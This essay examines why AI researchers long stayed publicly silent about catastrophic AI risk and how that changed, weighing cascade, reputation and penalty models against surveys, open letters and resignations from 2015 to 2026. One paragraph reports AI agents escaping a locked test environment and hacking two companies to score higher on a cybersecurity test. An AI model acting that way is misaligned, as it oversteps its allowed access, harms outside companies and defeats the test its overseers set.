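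The cascade and reputation models make different predictions when missing a real danger would be much worse than raising a false alarm. In the cascade model, researchers who thought a 10 percent chance of catastrophe was reason enough to speak would all speak. In the reputation model, a researcher who wants to look like a good judge considers only which outcome is more likely. Carol, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 43 percent, therefore stays silent even if she thinks a much smaller chance would justify a warning.

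Researchers who start out thinking the danger improbable can all stay silent without copying one another. Someone who starts at 5 percent and receives a worrying signal moves to 11 percent, still far below one half. If she wants to look right, she should stay silent, and so should her colleagues. Ottaviani and Sørensen argue more generally that choices can reveal information only if the starting belief is not too extreme, which for a signal of this strength means between 30 and 70 percent. The median answers in AI Impacts' surveys were lower, at 5 or 10 percent. A field could therefore be full of people who think the risk is real and important but say nothing because they expect most warnings to end in embarrassment.

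The weakness of this argument is that researchers can state a probability. Someone who says there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe has not been proved wrong if none occurs. Whether her reputation survives depends on whether her audience remembers the figure or only that she predicted doom. Timing also works against her, because each decade without a catastrophe makes her look more mistaken, and the event that would fully vindicate her might leave nobody alive to recognize that she was right. Smaller accidents could vindicate her sooner.

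Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding also required good judges to make similar mistakes, so that a manager who contradicted an earlier one would make both look incompetent. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that this condition is necessary only for one particular starting belief. The dispute matters little for AI, because researchers read the same papers and the good judges among them probably make similar mistakes.

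Reputational herding models use different payoffs from the cascade model but keep its fixed order of decisions. The second manager sees the first manager's decision, and observers can see when a manager decides not to invest. A researcher who declines to warn about AI leaves no record of that decision. If catastrophe came, nobody could say that she had considered the question and got it wrong, so silence would be safer for her than declining to invest is for a manager.

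### Costs on the record and costs feared

Several people have described ridicule first-hand. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, told MIT Technology Review in 2020 that talking about artificial general intelligence in the early 2000s put you on "the lunatic fringe". He remembered a lot of eye-rolling at conferences when the company began in 2010. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. These penalties were mild and did not ruin Legg. He publicly called AI his number one risk for the century in 2011, and Google bought his company three years later. A student without a company of their own might have taken the eye-rolling more seriously.

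Employers have also controlled what their researchers publish. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. That month Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on AI ethics, lost her job after a dispute about a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned, and she said it had fired her. The dispute is good evidence that a company may resist criticism of its products. It is only indirect evidence of how a company would treat warnings of catastrophe, because the paper was about bias, environmental impact and misleading text.

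Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, gave a milder account when he left in October 2024. He wrote that the company's constraints on publishing had become too much for him. He also thought some constraints were reasonable in industry, and had helped write OpenAI's.

The clearest documentary evidence of penalties for speaking out comes from contracts. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention its existence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance there, refused to sign and said the equity at stake made up most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he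 had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI then told former employees that it would release most of them from the promise.

The threat was therefore real and in writing, though OpenAI says it never penalized anyone. Somebody who signed to protect her savings would have kept quiet whether or not the company meant to carry out the threat.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that prevent criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks they were concerned about were not yet regulated. Eleven were current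 or former OpenAI employees. The four still at the company all signed anonymously, and the five who gave their names had all left.

This is unusually direct evidence of fear, because people with similar views and knowledge behaved differently depending on whether they still had something to lose. It doesn't show that the fear was well founded. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed that spring, said this was partly because he had sent its board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied this and said he had leaked information.

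Fear of speaking has persisted. In October 2025, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, publicly objected to the company's subpoenas of non-profit organisations that had criticised it, and wrote that he was possibly risking his whole career by doing so. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids the largest AI developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks to officials or managers, but it does little to protect those who want to speak to a newspaper.

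People also tend to overestimate social penalties. Centola and colleagues cite four experiments by Kenneth Savitsky, Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich, in which people who had made a public blunder expected harsher judgement than they received. So some researchers worried about AI risk may have stayed silent to avoid a reaction that would never have come. That would still count as a norm under Bicchieri's definition, which depends on what people expect.

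### How much of the silence can penalties explain?

Contracts can explain only a small part of the silence. They bind the staff of a few companies, and two thirds of the respondents in Field's survey of AI experts worked in universities. They also forbid criticism of an employer, which is different from saying that AI could cause a catastrophe. Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the May 2023 statement about extinction, so their employees had little reason to expect punishment for agreeing with it in general terms. Contracts are more likely to suppress specific evidence that outsiders cannot work out by reasoning, such as a test that went badly or a safety promise that managers broke.

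The testimony comes from an unrepresentative group. Journalists are more likely to report on people who suffered for speaking than on people who were politely ignored. People who spoke after years of silence also have a reason to blame pressure, because it is a more flattering explanation than inattention. Hinton and Bengio, whose accounts of changing their minds are the best known, are among the few scientists eminent enough to speak at little risk. But the testimony also leaves out penalties, because the people with the most to lose are still silent. There is little first-hand evidence about them, and Jacob Coxon's remark that colleagues express fear in private is second-hand.

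The penalty account can also become circular, if the only evidence for the norm is the silence it is meant to explain. Bicchieri's definition suggests measuring the norm separately. A survey could ask researchers whether their colleagues would think less of someone who warned publicly about catastrophe, and whether they would themselves. If few expected disapproval, the penalty account would fail for most of the field. If many expected it but few would disapprove themselves, the norm would rest on a mistaken belief about colleagues, and publishing the survey might end it.

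Pressure can also push people towards expressing alarm. Doubters stand out among people as worried as those who attended the Harvard event on AI risk. Someone paid by a charity that funds work on catastrophic risk has an obvious reason to keep quiet if she stops believing in the risk. Since 2023, a young researcher who thinks the danger is nonsense has had to contradict some of the most famous scientists in the field. Some respondents in Field's survey agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that such risks are overstated. They may have been paying lip service to the first view, but they could also have held both sincerely.

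Comparing what researchers say anonymously and publicly can help show whether they face more pressure to stay quiet or to sound alarmed. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments in the 1950s, as Centola and colleagues describe them, people publicly agreed with a group judgement they knew to be false, but stopped doing so when they could answer anonymously. Researchers should likewise express more worry in confidence than in public if pressure keeps them quiet, and less if it makes them sound alarmed. The confidential surveys suggest that thousands of worried researchers have never spoken publicly, so pressure towards silence has probably been stronger across the field as a whole. The gap between private and public worry overstates that pressure, because most people who saw a 10 percent risk would not make a public statement about it even if they had no particular fear of their colleagues.

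## How researchers began to speak, and which account fits

Well-known AI researchers rarely warned of catastrophe in public before 2023, but many have since. Competing explanations of the earlier silence imply different ways it should have ended, so looking at who spoke, and after what events, can help us choose between them.

| | Cascade | Waiting | Pluralistic ignorance | Norms and penalties | Sincere disbelief |
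|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private worry during the silence | Lower than researchers' own evidence warrants | High at first, falling as the silence lasts | High, but researchers think colleagues aren't worried | High, and researchers may know that colleagues are worried too | Low, or the question never came up |
| Effect of a small piece of public news | Can end the silence | Can set off a burst | Little | Little | Little |
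| Effect of publishing survey results alone | Can end the silence | Can end the wait | Ends the silence | Little, unless people had overestimated disapproval | Little |
| Who speaks first | The next person with worrying evidence, whatever their rank | The best informed or the most alarmed | Anyone willing to stand alone | People with little to lose | People whom new evidence persuades first |
| How fast others follow | One at a time | Within days | Quickly, once they see that others agree | Anything from nobody to nearly everybody, depending on thresholds | As fast as the evidence persuades them |

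A survey could end a cascade because the answers would reveal evidence that nobody had acted on. If the risk is serious, about seven in ten researchers in the original model would report the 43 percent estimate that goes with a worrying signal. Anyone who read the results could infer that most of the field has worrying evidence, and would therefore have good reason to speak.

Large pieces of news are a poor test, because a striking enough event could make people speak under almost any of these accounts.

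### The dates

Reporters counted signatures on different days, so their figures differ. Fortune (2023) put the letter of March 2023 at over 1,100 prominent signatories. For the letter of July 2026, SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) gave 1,134 on the day of publication. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) gave the higher figure in its title a day later, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted 1,324 on 2 August. The audience figures for the resignations come from Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) and, for Jacob Coxon's, from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

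| Date | Event | Signatures or audience |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial" | Many prominent researchers |
| March 2023 | Open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing advanced AI | Over 1,100 prominent early signatories |
| 1 May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, who has just left Google, warns of AI's dangers | One person, worldwide coverage |
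| 30 May 2023 | Statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading companies, among others |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike leave OpenAI, and Leike criticises its safety culture | 6.1 million views of Leike's post |
| June 2024 | *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* | 13 current and former employees |
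| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma resigns from Anthropic, warning that "the world is in peril" | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
| 28 July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from employees of AI companies | 1,134 signatures, rising to 1,324 |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Over 110 million views |

The signatories of the 2015 letter asked for research, and those of the July 2026 letter asked for tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Someone could sign either letter without thinking a catastrophe was likely. Anyone who thought the danger was imaginary would have found the extinction statement much harder to sign.

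### Two early chances to break the silence

The 2015 letter came out of a closed meeting in Puerto Rico hosted by the physicist Max Tegmark. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reports that someone advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights between AI researchers and people who worried about AI safety. An earlier meeting at Asilomar in California had ended in scepticism about the subject, but this one ended with prominent researchers signing a statement of shared concern. When Elon Musk pledged ten million dollars for AI safety work, academics applied for the money instead of mocking him.

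No wave of warnings followed the letter for eight years, though it should have encouraged worried researchers if they had been keeping quiet only because they thought they were alone. The letter's mild wording may be one reason. Someone with no fear of catastrophe could also want "robust and beneficial" AI, so colleagues could infer little about a researcher's worries from a signature.

The New Yorker's reporting supports two other explanations. The first is that some researchers didn't believe in the danger. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, called it "ridiculous" to discuss such things so early because AI was "eons away". Oren Etzioni, who had used the phrase "Frankenstein complex" to dismiss dystopian visions, said that most of the disagreement was about timing. The second is polarisation. The article describes an atmosphere so polarised that it was hard to take a middle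 position in public, so a researcher with moderate worries could have expected trouble from both sides.

Published survey results were the second chance for researchers to break their silence. Grace pointed out in her essay on fire alarms that by September 2021 people could already cite the median machine learning researcher's estimate of a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The figure had been available for years, and researchers stayed about as quiet as before.

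This is weak evidence against pluralistic ignorance, the account under which publishing a survey should matter most. A worried researcher who saw a median of 5 percent for disaster, next to larger probabilities for good outcomes, would hardly conclude that most of her colleagues shared her worry, and many researchers may never have seen the survey. The cascade account does no better, since the result was also public news about what colleagues thought, and such news should easily break a rational cascade. Sincere disbelief and norms backed by penalties are both compatible with a survey that changes nothing.

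### Hinton and Bengio on why they had not spoken

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio have both explained why they didn't warn of catastrophe earlier. They mostly describe a change of belief, with some mention of discomfort and very little of deference to colleagues.

Hinton said in May 2023 that he had thought systems more intelligent than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", as WRTV reported. People often misremember their earlier views, especially after a public conversion, but Hinton's were recorded at the time. At a Royal Society conference in 2015, a New Yorker reporter heard him tell the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070". By May 2023 his tentative estimate was 5 to 20 years.

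At the same conference he was already gloomy about control, saying that less intelligent things had no good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He said he carried on with the research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". These remarks appeared in print while he was working for Google, so he had not been strictly silent. By 2023 he had mainly changed his estimate of how soon the problem would arrive. The columnist Parmy Olson wrote that week that his concerns would have been more effective several years earlier (Olson (2023), in *Warnings from AI’s ‘godfather’ should have come sooner*), but at that time he had regarded the danger as one for the second half of the century.

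Hinton has since said that he was slow to recognise the risk. In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that other people had recognised it 20 years before, and that he had seen only a few years ago that it was real and might come soon. "I wish I'd thought about safety earlier," he told reporters in December 2024, according to CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024).

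Of all leading researchers, Bengio has given the fullest account of how his view of AI risk changed. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he recalls that for most of his career he didn't think about harmful uses of his work, because the results seemed so far from human abilities. He read a preprint of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on losing control of AI and understood the argument, but expected human-level AI to be "decades to centuries away". When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him. GPT-4 then showed clear progress at reasoning. He revised his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence.

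He comes closest to describing deference when he says he believed arguments for dismissing the risk that were, and remained, common among AI researchers. But accepting a common argument because it seems sound is different from setting aside one's own worry because colleagues are calm, and neither he nor Hinton describes doing the latter. Hinton describes almost the reverse, since he did not defer to people who were warning him.

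This is weaker evidence against a cascade than it seems. People can be influenced without noticing it, and almost everyone in the smoke experiment denied having paid much attention to the others in the room. Hinton and Bengio were also the people whom others would have copied. Their accounts show how little a doctoral student would have learned from their calm, but not whether she kept quiet because of them. A student in 2020 who assumed that Bengio had weighed the case and rejected it would have been half right, since he had read the book but, by his own description, was "somehow looking the other way".

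The phrase points to a discomfort that none of the five accounts includes. Bengio writes that it was painful to think that his life's work might be destructive, and that human nature leads people to brush such thoughts aside or look for reassuring arguments. A researcher with no colleagues could feel this discomfort, and if it led them to dismiss the risk, they would report sincere disbelief even in a confidential survey.

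Hinton's discomfort was about his employer. Fortune (2023) quotes him telling MIT Technology Review that he wanted to discuss safety without worrying about the effect on Google's business: "As long as I’m paid by Google, I can’t do that." He also said Google had acted very responsibly, so he seems to have been more worried about embarrassing the company than about being punished.

Hinton and Bengio saw the same systems and changed their minds in the same few months, but Hinton worked for Google and Bengio was a university professor. Bengio signed the pause letter in March. Hinton did not. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* reports that he told the company in March that he was leaving. He gave his warning on 1 May. Working for a company may therefore have delayed him by a month or two, or by less, because he thought a pause "utterly unrealistic"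 and might not have signed in any case.

In University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024), Bengio says that many people in the field were worried but "didn’t speak up for fear of being judged". This is some of the best testimony for the penalty account because he knows a great many AI researchers, though it is second-hand and he gives no numbers. In the same interview he recalls that for a long time only "a few nuts like me" were urging caution. That is hard to reconcile with his essay from a year earlier, where he says he ignored the dangers for most of his career. He may have had different dangers in mind, but the mismatch is still a reason to give more weight to what researchers said at the time, such as Hinton's remark about 2070, than to what they remember.

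### Better systems as the whole explanation

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, the same month as the pause letter and weeks before Hinton's departure. The simplest explanation for the sudden warnings is that researchers saw AI improve sharply.

The timing alone can't separate this from a cascade, because public news also breaks cascades. The size of the change in belief is more informative. If "decades to centuries away" meant that Bengio saw a 5 percent chance of human-level AI within 20 years, then moving to 90 percent multiplied his odds by about 170. That is roughly the effect of six worrying signals in a row, each 70 percent accurate. A researcher silenced by a cascade needs only about one such signal to speak up. Bengio's figure is for timing, not the chance of catastrophe, but distance in time was his main reason for dismissing the risk. Evidently, he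 needed much more than a little evidence to change his mind.

The cascade account also has to explain why smaller pieces of news before 2022 had so little effect. By 2021 Grace could list several advances that might worry people, including GPT-3 and AI systems that wrote code. Tomaso Poggio of MIT had predicted in an interview that a machine that could describe an image was at least twenty years away, and Google announced one a month later. He dismissed its captions as automatic associations. If the field had been one worrying signal away from speaking, such events should have produced at least a few brief waves of warnings. Defenders of the account could reply that researchers didn't see these advances as evidence of catastrophic risk, but then researchers had little worry for a cascade to suppress.

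New evidence does not explain everything, however. LeCun saw the same systems as Hinton and Bengio and still puts the chance of catastrophe near zero, so the evidence persuaded only people already disposed to read it that way. The typical author in AI Impacts' surveys gave the same 5 percent estimate in October 2023 as in 2016, so the systems that alarmed Hinton and Bengio had not visibly raised most authors' estimates.

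The waiting account also has trouble explaining that stability. If thousands of worried researchers had been waiting to hear from the best-informed, private estimates should have gone up within months of two of the most respected people in the field speaking.

Comparisons between people at the same moment best avoid the confound, because everyone is responding to equally capable systems. One such comparison is between Bengio and Hinton in March 2023. Another is among the signatories of the 2024 *Right to Warn* letter, where everyone still at OpenAI signed anonymously while some of those who had left gave their names. Both comparisons show that people's positions affect what they say in public. It is harder to think of a comparison that would isolate a cascade, because it would need two groups of researchers with the same evidence, only one of which knew that respected colleagues had stayed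 quiet.

### The letter and the resignation of 2026

Two years after thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn*, more than a thousand employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it.

Of the 1,324 people who had signed the letter by 2 August, 1,134 (about 86 percent) were on the list by the first evening, and the list grew by only 190 names over the next five days. The organisers had probably collected most of the early names in private, so the high first count is not good evidence of a sudden rush. Private collection hides the low counts that put off many of the London students. It also makes the letter's public growth a poor measure of how fast researchers follow one another.

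The penalty account explains well why so many signed the 2026 letter. The 2024 letter criticised the signatories' employers, whereas in 2026 the employers largely agreed. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said that the world may at some point need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to help create the tools for doing so. An employee who signs alongside her chief scientist, with the company's public support, has little to fear. She may also have signed partly because her chief scientist did.

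New evidence again came before the letter. On 21 July, a week earlier, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its own training. If the organisers began collecting names before the disclosure, the breach can explain only some of the signatures.

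Employees have sometimes assumed that silence comes from not knowing what others think. Earlier in 2026, after the US government put pressure on AI companies, hundreds of Google and OpenAI staff signed a letter urging limits on military uses of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes the letter's argument that dividing the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The letter was a deliberate attempt to create common knowledge. It concerned a different subject, and people who write such letters do not represent those who stay quiet, but it shows that some insiders see pluralistic ignorance as a practical obstacle.

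After Coxon resigned in September, colleagues quickly and publicly agreed with Coxon. Within days Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that he put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent and that the company had no plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account.

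We would expect a burst like this from people waiting for someone to go first, or from people with low thresholds for speaking. It would be odd in a cascade, where people have talked themselves out of worrying. But the three work on AI safety for a living, so they had evidence of their own and had presumably reached their views long before. They also worked for a company whose chief executive had told Axios the previous year that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Speaking still carried some risk, since many people read Hubinger's post as a public relations blunder weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. We can learn little from this about researchers elsewhere who rarely think about the subject.

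### Was the alarm an availability cascade?

Lichtenberg asks why Coxon's post spread so much further than earlier ones, when more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. Coxon's post had about 18 times as many views as Leike's and about 110 times as many as Sharma's. One of his answers is that public opinion had changed. Between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's, opposition to data centres became a majority view in American polls, and by September 77 percent of respondents in one survey were worried about electricity prices. His other answer is Kuran and Sunstein's availability cascade.

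He then writes that an information cascade "formalizes the same idea". The two overlap, but people in an information cascade watch what others choose and reason correctly about the evidence behind those choices, whereas people in an availability cascade judge a danger by how easily it comes to mind. Repetition makes the danger come to mind more easily, whether or not anyone has learned anything. Kuran and Sunstein's full account also includes people who learn from others' apparent beliefs and people who profess a belief to remain socially acceptable. It therefore combines something like an information cascade with preference falsification and adds a mental shortcut that the economists' model leaves out.

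An availability cascade gets stronger with repetition, unlike an information cascade, which stays fragile however long it lasts. Suppose that each time someone hears that AI could kill everyone, familiarity alone raises the odds she gives it by a tenth. If she starts at a probability of 5 percent, she will be at 26 percent after hearing it twenty times.

Lichtenberg's evidence is mostly about reach. A post with over 110 million views was not necessarily seen by 110 million people, and those who saw it did not necessarily believe it. He is right that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the popularity of Coxon's claim is no evidence for or against it.

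People can be more alarmed about one danger than another for similar reasons. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* reports that the journalist Alex Reisner criticized Bengio for speaking about AI systems deceiving their creators in the future and not about the fake videos already affecting public debate. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci has warned that researchers are having "the wrong nightmares". If they are right, repetition may have made catastrophe easier to think of than more immediate harms. But O'Donovan and colleagues found that in 2024, more than a year after the extinction statement, researchers named misuse and misinformation far more often than existential risk, so repetition had not displaced those worries across the field.

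Availability could also have worked in the opposite direction before 2023. People seldom think about a danger that nobody mentions, so some researchers in a quiet field may never have considered AI risk. They would have been neither copying anyone's judgement nor hiding a private worry.

Among researchers, the most likely sign of an availability cascade is the rise in AI Impacts' median on the general wording, from 5 percent in October 2023 to 10 percent in December 2024, after a long run of famous warnings. Better systems could also have caused the rise, as could deference to Hinton and Bengio, which would make it an information cascade of alarm. A future survey could ask people whose estimates had risen to name the result or argument that changed their minds. Those who could name one probably responded to evidence. People who named only a person probably deferred, and anyone who could name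 neither may have just heard the claim many times.
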